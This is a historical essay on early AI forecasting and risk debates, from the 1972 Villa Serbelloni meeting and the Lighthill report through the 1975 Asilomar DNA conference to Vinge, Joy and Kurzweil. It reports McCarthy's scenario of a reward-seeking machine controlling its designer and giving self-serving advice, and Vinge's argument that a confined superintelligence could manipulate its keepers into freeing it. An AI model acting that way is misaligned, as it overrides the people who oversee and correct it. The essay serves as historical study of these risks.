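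McCarthy wrote that a lot depended on how people achieved AI. He wanted researchers to work out the nature of intelligence and then program it, and he thought this approach the most likely to succeed. The alternative, a system that improved itself in ways its builders did not understand, could be dangerous without precautions. If someone programmed a machine to get its designer to press a reward button, the machine "may find it easier to do this by controlling him" than by pleasing him. It would then be seeking power over its designer as the easiest way to get the reward, even though nobody had programmed it to want power. So McCarthy's reassurance about motives holds only for machines whose builders understand them. But he judged existing efforts to build self-improving systems "too primitive to be dangerous".

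In his *Nature* article, Michie described the best programs of the day. One outperformed postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compound, and a robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump by touch from two main pieces, plus a gasket and six screws. Michie wrote that going to the tobacconist's and back was much harder for a computer than going to the moon. A computer with no ability to plan could manage the moon trip because its programmers had provided for every likely situation, but on the trip to the tobacconist's the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. He thought the ability most central to intelligence was drawing general rules from examples, which was also the ability researchers understood least.

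McCarthy expected the AI that people could already build to matter less to society than home computer terminals and the information services that would come with them. That was a good forecast for at least the next four decades. He ended by doubting that the meeting was worth holding, writing, "We may just waste each other's time." A later history of AI reported that he had refused to go, but Powell found that he did attend.

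### Whether policy could wait

McCarthy argued that policy on the use of human-level AI could wait until people knew more about it. He reasoned that by the time they understood it well enough to build it, they would also know much more about the consequences of each policy. Once they had an intelligent machine, one of the first things they could ask it was how to use it.

This argument assumes that people will understand what they build, as Arthur Samuel had also assumed when he argued that control would keep up with ability. But McCarthy had just described how a system that improves itself in ways nobody understands might reach human level while its builders know little more about the consequences than they did before. His argument for waiting therefore depends on his forecast that the approach he favoured would win. That forecast was wrong, and today's leading systems are neural networks.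 It was reasonable in 1972, when almost every program that worked well had been written by hand, but Good had already backed neural networks in the 1965 paper that Michie had put on the reading list.

Even if builders understand their machine, they may understand it too late. Suppose that laws and safeguards take fifteen years to prepare, and that researchers learn how to build the machine five years before they finish it. Anyone who waits for that knowledge before starting on the safeguards will finish them ten years late. The delay is the same whether the machine is finished in 1977 or in 2472, so even if AI was centuries away, waiting was safe only if there would be enough warning.

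Asking the machine for advice has a different problem. A machine that has learned to control its designer would give whatever advice kept the rewards coming. People would need some reason to trust it before they asked, so the safeguards would have to be in place first.

There were still good reasons to wait. Detailed rules written in 1972 would have covered hand-written programs, and most would have been useless for neural networks. Nobody could have said what a law on human-level AI should require, and such a law would have taken resources to write and enforce. McCarthy was also writing only about policy on how to use such machines, and his argument is much weaker as a reason to delay research. People could have started work in 1972 on programs that understand other programs, as the group itself suggested, and that work would have been useful even if human-level AI never came. Powell points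 out that worry about incomprehensible programs has since led to a demand for "explainability" in AI.

### Michie's poll

In his *Nature* article, Michie also published the earliest known survey of when AI researchers expected human-level machines. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI took part in 1972. Michie admitted that such forecasts had no objective basis and that he could only collect opinions. He did not explain how the sixty-seven were chosen or how many others declined, and AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, could not establish whether he had run the poll himself. Powell's research suggests that he did, because he used the same questionnaire at Villa Serbelloni, giving each participant one copy for the first day and another for the last.

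The questionnaire asked how many years it would take to develop a computing system with intelligence approximating that of an adult human. It did not define this any further. Muehlhauser gives the answers as other researchers tabulated them in 1973:

| Expected wait for adult human-level intelligence | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

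The respondents did not generally expect human-level machines soon. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that their median answer was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of surveys since. However, they seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected thirty-five years may have had to round up to fifty. They had also had sixteen years since the Dartmouth project to see how hard the work was, so their caution in 1972 does not show what they would have answered in 1957, when Simon gave his speech.

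The 27% were wrong, as 1992 passed without any such machine. The people who chose fifty years are harder to judge because the question was so vague. No machine in 2022 could do everything an adult can, but within three years some systems could pass professional exams. Their forecast was very good if "approximating" is read loosely, but too early if it is read strictly. Muehlhauser adds that nobody seems to have asked respondents how confident they were. Someone who answered "more than 50 years" might still have thought there was a one-in-four chance of an earlier date.

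Michie's questionnaire also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who answered, about half called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people skipped the question. "Substantial" is also imprecise, since one person may have meant 5% and another 50%. Still, in 1972 close to half of those who answered thought the risk worth taking seriously. Most respondents also expected success in AI to improve human intellectual and cultural life. They may have thought both outcomes possible, or the hopeful and the worried may have been different people. Michie published no breakdown that would show which, or whether those who expected human-level machines soonest feared them most.

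As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody surveyed experts on this subject again until 2005.

### The Delphi study of 1973

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), who tabulated Michie's poll, also carried out their own study, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They thought that machines were still far from anything like human thought. But they believed it was becoming more important to understand the effects of AI because its applications were gaining influence over people's lives, so they asked about products.

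The researchers described their method in the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum (1974). They listed 21 possible products and tried the list on a workshop of engineers, who had to imagine advising the board of a company with money to invest in AI. They then sent a questionnaire to 41 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took each expert about five hours, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. The researchers also asked people to rate their own expertise, but suspected that true experts rated themselves too low and novices too high, which gave the novices' answers too much weight. They tried to correct for this but found no fully satisfactory way to do it.

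| Product | Prototype expected |
|---|---|
| A system that recognises people by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s |
| A machine that people can teach any new game, as they would teach a person | By 1980 |
| A factory robot with coordinated eye and hand | About 1980 |
| A system that takes data directly from patients and diagnoses them | About 1980 |
| A tutor nearly as good as a human teacher | Early 1980s |
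| A typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed, as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s |

The first forecast was partly right, since police were matching fingerprints by computer in the 1980s. Most of the others were decades too early. Machines could not transcribe ordinary speech about as well as a typist until the 2010s, and no computer tutor could hold a real conversation with a student until the 2020s. The researchers made this mistake even though they knew that people tend to overestimate what will happen soon and underestimate what will happen later. They also explained why dictation would be hard. To follow a complaint about a car that has run over a toy in a driveway, a listener must work out that "it" means the accident in one clause, the toy in the next and the driveway in the one after. Nobody knew how to give a computer that much everyday knowledge.

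Together with Michie's poll, the dates suggest that by the early 1970s researchers had become cautious about human-level intelligence but remained very optimistic about individual products. They seem not to have noticed how much general understanding some of those products would need.

Firschein and colleagues also wrote about dangers, most of them near-term. Some mobile robots were already fast and strong enough to injure anyone in their way. Other machines might put people out of work, help governments monitor citizens, or leave decisions to fewer people. The researchers asked who would decide whether a machine's built-in judgments were antisocial, and proposed a review board like those for safety and ethics in medicine. The board would include AI researchers and legal and political advisers, and could set standards, recommend laws and issue safety guidelines for robots working near people.

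The group at Villa Serbelloni could have recommended this two years earlier without knowing anything about human-level AI. It would not have protected anyone from a machine that controlled its designer, but a board that dealt with dangerous robots in 1974 would at least have been in place when the machines improved.

### Powell's charge against the participants

Powell accepts that these researchers raised real questions about their own work, correcting earlier historians, who had treated Weizenbaum as almost the only critic inside the field. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) supports her, reporting that the main international AI conference that year gave three sessions to the funding, applications and impact of AI. But Powell also argues that the men at the villa were being "disingenuous" when they called 1972 "too early". In her view, they wanted to protect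 their funding, and their own hopeful speculation about AI had already decided the matter for them.

Powell's best evidence is that the researchers speculated constantly. They filled in forecasts, listed dangers and suggested remedies, and only then concluded that the time was not ripe. McCarthy claimed not to know whether AI was five or five hundred years away, yet he was confident that it would help people understand the consequences of their policies. He was much readier to rely on guesses about benefits than about harm. Powell's evidence about Michie is the timing. He had planned the meeting around threats from AI, but it acquired a second purpose, finding useful applications, while Lighthill's review was putting his department at risk.

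The charge of insincerity is harder to prove. A person can honestly list the dangers of a technology and still think it too soon to make policy about them, as McCarthy did in his letter. He also told his colleague that success might take five hundred years and that one approach to AI could be dangerous, which someone guarding his funding would have left out. Powell takes the words "too early to speculate" from a later history, on the same page that wrongly reports that McCarthy refused to attend. In the letter, McCarthy speculated freely but wanted to postpone policy.

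Balfour's opinion also counts against her explanation. He doubted whether "the time is yet right", and as a banker he had no AI laboratory to protect. Powell attributes McCarthy's view to his optimism about AI, and the worry about funding mainly to Michie. She adds that more research is needed to show how the two motives combined in each participant. Her evidence supports a milder criticism, that the participants examined the case for acting more critically than the case for carrying on, and had an interest in doing so.

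Michie's actions after the meeting are hard to reconcile with the accusation that he wanted to put the subject off. He asked for £4,000 to pay for a two-year study, although Lord Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for it. He tried to hold a second conference, in Greece, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. He now looked outside computing and invited the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. By then Balfour was his main correspondent on the social implications of machine intelligence.

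## From the Lighthill report to the warning of an AI winter, 1973 to 1984

While Michie was trying to arrange a second conference, the council that funded much of Britain's university science was losing confidence in AI. Over the next decade, AI researchers worried more about having promised too much than about machines taking over.

### Machine translation and Lighthill's survey

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". Its chairman was John Pierce, whom Minsky and McCarthy had failed to win over in 1961. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Fluent machine translation of general text took about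 another fifty years, so the committee was right about the immediate prospect.

Britain's Science Research Council went on to question AI as a whole. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked on AI, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He called it the personal view of a layman after two months of reading and conversation, but it was less independent than that suggests. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that throughout his career he had believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers at the time, and Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*,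 suggests that the cost worried the council.

Lighthill divided AI into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, or machines that do a particular job, such as reading print or assembling a product. Category C was computer modelling of the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, which he also called "building robots", was work on machines that imitate human abilities, such as playing chess or stacking blocks, without doing anything useful. He thought that automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. The bridge had achieved so little that he doubted whether AI was a single field. He expected automation to merge with engineering and brain modelling with biology over the next 25 years, while the bridge lost prestige and then funding.

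Michie had set out much the same scheme in his own report to the council in the 1960s, including a bridge marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken the scheme from Michie, directly or indirectly.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointment, researchers' failure to recognise how fast possibilities multiply. A program that solves problems by searching tries sequences of steps. If it has *n* choices at each step and looks *r* steps ahead, it has *n*^*r* sequences to check. For example, a puzzle might have 30 possible moves at every step, and a computer might check a million sequences a second, which would have been very fast in 1973.

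| Steps ahead | Sequences to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | Under 1 second |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 8 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two steps further in the same time, so waiting for better hardware did not help much. A good heuristic helps far more. If a rule of thumb rejects all but three of the moves at each step, a ten-step search has to check only 59,049 sequences, which takes less than a tenth of a second.

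Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when their programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Chess programs played about as well as an English county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had supplied the rules for scoring positions. Some researchers had taken new hope from a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could converse about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it, but pointed out that a large computer could only just keep up a slow conversation about the blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to a much wider subject.

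In 1972 respected scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought the goal was "as remote as ever". He reported that people who had studied the work generally believed no system would learn effectively from a large and general body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate about the twenty-first. His forecast was much better than his correspondents', but he did worse on particular products. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were reading handwritten cheques with neural networks, which learn from examples. Lighthill had thought that such learning would work only for very small problems.

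### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wanted the B in Lighthill's category B to stand for "basic" research. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, which was why they studied heuristics, and that nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would take them. This is the best answer to Lighthill in the volume, because slow progress on a hard problem doesn't show that the problem isn't worth studying. Lighthill had also wondered whether men built robots because they couldn't give birth, and Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work. But he conceded that much British research was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, at once.

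Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans without asking for their opinions. He said that AI researchers used robots to test theories of intelligence, as engineers used wind tunnels to test theories of flight. Michie's colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins mostly sided with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins valued AI for what it could show about human thought, and in his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for such work.

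McCarthy argued against Lighthill in a debate that the BBC televised in June 1973, and then in print in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected in the review that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main subject, which was how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was a person or a machine. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used ordinary engineering rather than AI. McCarthy answered that the system worked because radio signals guided the aircraft to a straight, clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

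McCarthy was nearly as hard on his own field. He wrote that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked. Some had invented general schemes for intelligence and then published dates by which computers would reach certain levels, and he asked them to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He had made a forecast of his own, and lost a £250 bet that depended on chess programs getting well beyond amateur level by 1978.

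Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the report. According to one history quoted by Muehlhauser, the government ended its support at all but two universities. It is hard to say how much of this Lighthill caused. The council had doubts before it approached him, and he gave it no costed recommendations. Michie's department was also already in trouble. Richard Gregory had left in 1970, and the remaining researchers were competing for computer time. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill maintained that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines.

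### Whether the 1970s were a slump

Some histories date the first AI winter from about 1973, when Lighthill's report came out and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, cut its spending on AI. According to the textbook that describes the cancelled translation projects, the bad years started in 1966, and money for neural networks almost disappeared after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple ones had severe limits. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of AI, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepts that basic research had difficulties in the 1970s, but says the promise of applications kept total funding up.

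These accounts disagree less than their labels suggest, because they cover different countries and different kinds of work. The decade went very differently for a British robot builder than for an American writing programs for industry. The histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard HLMI would be. The change could be quick. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974, but by the time he joined it a few years later, its methods were failing on larger problems.

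At a Stanford panel in May 1978, all the speakers agreed that AI was still in its infancy. According to Freksa's *The Future of AI and its Impact on Society*, McCarthy compared AI with genetics, where it had taken 90 years to get from Mendel's laws to the genetic code. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon expected short-term success to come mainly from more computing power and less from a better understanding of intelligence.

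### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that some uses of computers were wrong however fast or slowly AI advanced. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped that programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not replace people in work that depends on respect, understanding or love, even if they could do it. He did not want machines to act as therapists or judges. He also opposed projects whose side effects might be irreversible and hard to foresee. One of his examples was speech recognition, which he feared governments would use to monitor telephone calls.

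McCarthy replied the same year in a review called *An Unreasonable Book*. He thought it would be moral to use a program as a therapist if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce such a program. Weizenbaum had criticised him for asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by the question, as long as "tell" could mean "eventually tell". He also warned that when moralising is as vehement and vague as Weizenbaum's, it invites abuse by people in authority.

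McCarthy judged a machine therapist by whether the patient got better, while Weizenbaum believed that the patient deserved to be understood by another person. No forecast could settle that disagreement, but their dispute over speech recognition was more practical. Both were partly right, because the technology has made it much cheaper to monitor conversations and has also helped many people who cannot type.

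Few AI researchers seem to have taken up Weizenbaum's question. At a second panel, held at Berkeley in May 1978 on AI's effects on society, Hubert Dreyfus spent about twenty minutes on whether people are programmed. Someone in the audience compared AI with atomic research and asked the speakers how they felt about their work. Nilsson answered that his work was important for society, and that he could imagine circumstances in which he would work on "some defense item". Freksa complained that the speakers never discussed whether the atomic comparison was valid or what responsibility they had. Nilsson did worry that advertisers would one day send him unwanted electronic messages, and that he would need a program to filter them out.

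### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The next boom came from expert systems, the kind of program Lighthill had said could work. Trappl (1986), in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a sample session with MYCIN, which advised on infections. The user enters where a blood sample came from, what shape the bacteria are and how they react to a standard stain, and MYCIN recommends two antibiotics with exact doses. Trappl thought developers had probably built more than a thousand expert systems by the mid-1980s.

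In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, with $45 million for the first three years. Other governments responded with larger sums. The US Defense Department asked for $600 million for military research, mostly in AI, and Britain started the Alvey programme, which restored the funding AI had lost after Lighthill's report. Trappl noticed that more and more of his colleagues were working for defence agencies, and that even some in universities wondered whether their position was uncomfortably close to that of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

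Press coverage from the time supports Muehlhauser's view that the excitement was mainly about narrow products, even though the Japanese plan sounds like a bet on HLMI (it ended in 1992 without producing anything of the kind). In 1982 *Fortune* opened an article by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, then devoted the rest to how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later, Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale told the magazine that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical.

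Published forecasts also suggest that few people had HLMI in mind. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, searched for individual predictions of HLMI and found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The real number was higher, because the search missed some forecasts and Lighthill's letters show that people made others in private.

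All three forecasts came from extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. If the brain does a million times as much computing as today's machines, and machines double in power every two years, they will catch up after about twenty doublings, or forty years. If the estimate for the brain is a thousand times too low, they will need ten more doublings, or another twenty years. Even a very bad estimate therefore changes the date by a fairly modest amount, as long as the doubling continues. As with Good's early estimates, though, the date is only for the hardware. Reddy's remark of 1978 suggests why the method still deserved attention. Neural networks later improved greatly as researchers made them larger, which required the growth in computing that Moravec and Waltz were extrapolating.

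### The panel of 1984

At the American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel on whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records what the speakers said. McDermott described a worst case for the next five years, in which the Defense Department's self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up on the Fifth Generation, every AI start-up collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". He thought this unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

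Schank was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected that these groups would produce little and that the companies' presidents would then complain to the top of the Defense Department. He advised researchers to ask any company starting an AI group, "When do you expect what?" He also feared that young researchers would build expert systems and neglect science. Ten years earlier he had told a colleague that he could solve certain problems in ten years, but he now thought he might not solve them in fifty.

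B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State wanted researchers to tell users what each method could and could not do, and predicted an "AI dusk" milder than a winter. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, was the only speaker to dwell on the public's fears, which included surveillance and unemployment. He thought these fears were as strong as the inflated hopes, and urged the field to take a position on them, as physicists had on arms control.

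Two speakers doubted that the field would lose its funding if its results were disappointing. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures, but enough successes to keep the government interested. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built the expert system R1, argued that customers whose hopes proved too high would simply become better informed. An audience member asked for successful expert systems other than R1. McDermott named several, but he could not say how much anyone used them or what they saved, except for those at the company that used R1.

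Schank was closer to the truth. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, DARPA cut its AI spending soon afterward, and many expert-system companies failed. Many researchers avoided calling their work AI for years.

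## Two meetings at Asilomar: geneticists in 1975, AI researchers in 2009

After the expert-system business collapsed in the late 1980s, some of the boldest predictions about AI came from outside the field's mainstream. In February 2009 a group of leading AI researchers met to discuss them at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They chose the place partly because geneticists had met there in 1975 to decide what to do about a danger that was still hypothetical.

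### Berg's experiment and the moratorium

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They planned to put the new molecule into living *E. coli*, which would copy it as they multiplied. Robert Pollack, a biologist who had heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz, telephoned Berg and asked whether he realised how dangerous that would be. Bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape and settle in people's intestines. Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and friends and put the experiment on hold. Grace (2015) pieced this history together in *The Asilomar Conference* from interviews and published recollections, to see what it could teach people preparing for dangers from AI.

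Few laboratories could have copied Berg's work, because it took many enzymes and a lot of skill. About a year later, a student in his laboratory discovered an enzyme that made it easy. In June 1973, at a Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids, Herbert Boyer described methods that could join DNA from any two organisms. Some of the audience pointed out the hazards at once. The next morning the attendees voted overwhelmingly to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and by a smaller majority to publish their letter in *Science*.

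The academy set up a committee chaired by Berg, which called for a voluntary moratorium in July 1974. It asked scientists to postpone giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and to postpone joining genes from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. It asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA. The members kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. No law backed the request, and some members doubted that a small committee could stop anyone. Many scientists disliked the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to every account Grace found.

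### The meeting of February 1975

The moratorium was meant to last until an international conference could review the risks. The conference opened on 24 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers mixed talks about risk with talks about the science, because Berg expected scientists to get bored if they heard only about risk.

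Nobody could calculate the risks, so people argued from general principles and imagined cases. Bernard Davis of Harvard had written to Berg that bacteria in the gut were already picking up stray DNA. He reasoned that any combination that gave them an advantage would already be common in nature, so laboratory strains would die out and endanger only the people working with them. This was a good argument, but it did not rule out a strain that did harm before it died out. Another scientist hoped to give *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, the main material of plant fibre. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, worried that such bacteria would destroy the fibre in people's diets and cause bowel disease, perhaps including cancer. His correspondent answered that they might let hungry people get energy from plants they could not otherwise digest. Few participants knew about all three of the subjects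 needed to settle such questions, which were viruses, bacteria and the spread of disease.

On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a chance to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed anyone. Berg remembered that some of the audience "blanched". He thought the session changed the outcome, because people who had wanted to carry on now saw that they had to recommend something. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, warned repeatedly that if they did nothing, the public would condemn them and the government might legislate.

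The organisers drafted a statement that night. They expected to lose a vote on it, so they planned to present it as their own opinion. Brenner asked for a vote anyway, and the participants approved each section with no more than five or six votes against.

### Rules graded by risk

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended resuming most of this research, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

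| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted entry, cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure so that air flows inward, weakened bacteria |
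| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins | None considered adequate yet |

They also deferred experiments with more than 10 litres of culture if the bacteria could make something harmful. They expected safety to improve most from breeding bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. A calculation with invented escape and survival rates shows why they cared about both the volume of culture and the bacteria's ability to survive. Ten litres of dense culture holds about 10 trillion bacteria. If one in a million gets past the laboratory's barriers, 10 million escape. If one in 100 million of those can survive outside, the chance that at least one survives is roughly 10%. With a hundredth of a litre, the chance falls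 to about 0.01%.

The weakened bacteria were less safe than people believed. Breeders removed a gene the bacteria needed to make some nutrient, expecting any that escaped to starve. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that the weakened strains could live on what wild *E. coli* released when they broke open, which probably happens in sewers and intestines.

Berg and colleagues wanted the precautions to start strict and change as people learned more. A new advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, met the day after the conference ended. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations and made them a condition of its grants, so nearly every academic biologist had to follow them. Companies followed them voluntarily. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, complained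 that he spent a couple of years thinking only about regulations before starting his experiments.

Scientists then made huge numbers of recombinants without a serious accident, and the NIH relaxed its rules. By 1995 most experiments with recombinant DNA were unregulated, and some good high schools taught them. The historian Susan Wright thought officials had moved too fast, dismantling the controls after some five years without adequate knowledge of the hazards (in a passage reprinted in Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). A clean record doesn't rule out rare disasters. After a million experiments without an accident, one can be about 95% confident that the accident rate is below three in a million, but it might still be one in a million. Wright's objection was reasonable around 1980. It is much weaker now, since Berg counted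 hundreds of millions of experiments by 2004 and knew of no documented harm to public health.

### The dissenters and the missing subjects

Watson had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, but by the meeting he opposed any regulation. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, he heckled, saying they couldn't even measure the risks. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with Boyer, voted against letting the organisers write a statement afterwards and call it the consensus. He remembered seeing only two other hands raised, Watson's and Joshua Lederberg's, though the historian who quotes him put a question mark beside Lederberg's name.

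Cohen said that people who disagreed were afraid to say so, and that "a steam roller had taken over". If he was right, the vote exaggerated how much the participants agreed. The organisers had expected to lose, which suggests they had not arranged the result, but a show of hands in front of senior colleagues isn't a good test of what people think.

David Baltimore, another organiser, had announced at the opening session that they would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the military use of the new methods. Berg later explained that scientists felt they had no control over germ warfare. But one of the conference's working groups wrote that military uses were perhaps the greatest danger and urged an international treaty to ban them. Cobb adds that the Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar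 were involved. He also reports that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. If the press had known, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, argued that the participants considered only the hazards of experiments they wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. He also suspected the organisers of refusing to publish one group's dissent at length because a public disagreement might have encouraged others to take control. Berg and Baltimore replied to the complaint about scope that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They were probably right that a meeting about human genetic engineering would never have agreed on anything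 in four days, but excluding deliberate misuse meant ignoring the people most likely to make something dangerous.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy was the idea that scientists should regulate themselves. He thinks self-regulation preserves their independence in the short run but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". Berg believed instead that scientists had won the public's trust by calling attention to dangers in their own work. Some early evidence supports Hurlbut. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned some of the research for a time and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, and an activist group sued the NIH over its guidelines. Later distrust of biotechnology is harder to trace to Asilomar, because companies were by then making money from the technology and people had other reasons to be suspicious.

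### Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

The warnings that brought AI researchers to Asilomar began with the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" soon afterwards, a change he called the Singularity. AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades, so he gave dates that could be checked, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still about four years away.

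Like Hans Moravec, he relied mostly on steady growth in computing power. He also described, more clearly than most AI forecasters, what people would see if he was wrong. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers thought, machines would remain much too weak, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because any country that banned machines more intelligent than humans would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also rejected the idea of keeping such a machine locked up and using its advice. If it thought a million times as fast as its keepers, it could spend the equivalent of more than a century, within one hour of their time, working out which helpful suggestions would lead them to set it free. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough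 to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build machines without them. These arguments do not depend on his dates for the Singularity.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference. He was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules. His main reason was that accidents and abuses would for the first time be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups", as quoted in a news report kept by IATP, a farm-policy institute. He wanted people to give up research on technologies that could copy themselves.

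Kurzweil (2000), replying in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about what was coming but thought it inevitable, and called instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Berg's committee had asked for less than Joy did, since its members could list the experiments they wanted to postpone and expected to allow most of them later. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted human-level machines in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. By 2009 a film of the book was forthcoming, and Singularity University was starting courses in Silicon Valley.

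### The panel of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. He told The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that he had thought its members would sooner or later have to respond to "the rising voice of the technorati". He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. In 2008 he set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell.

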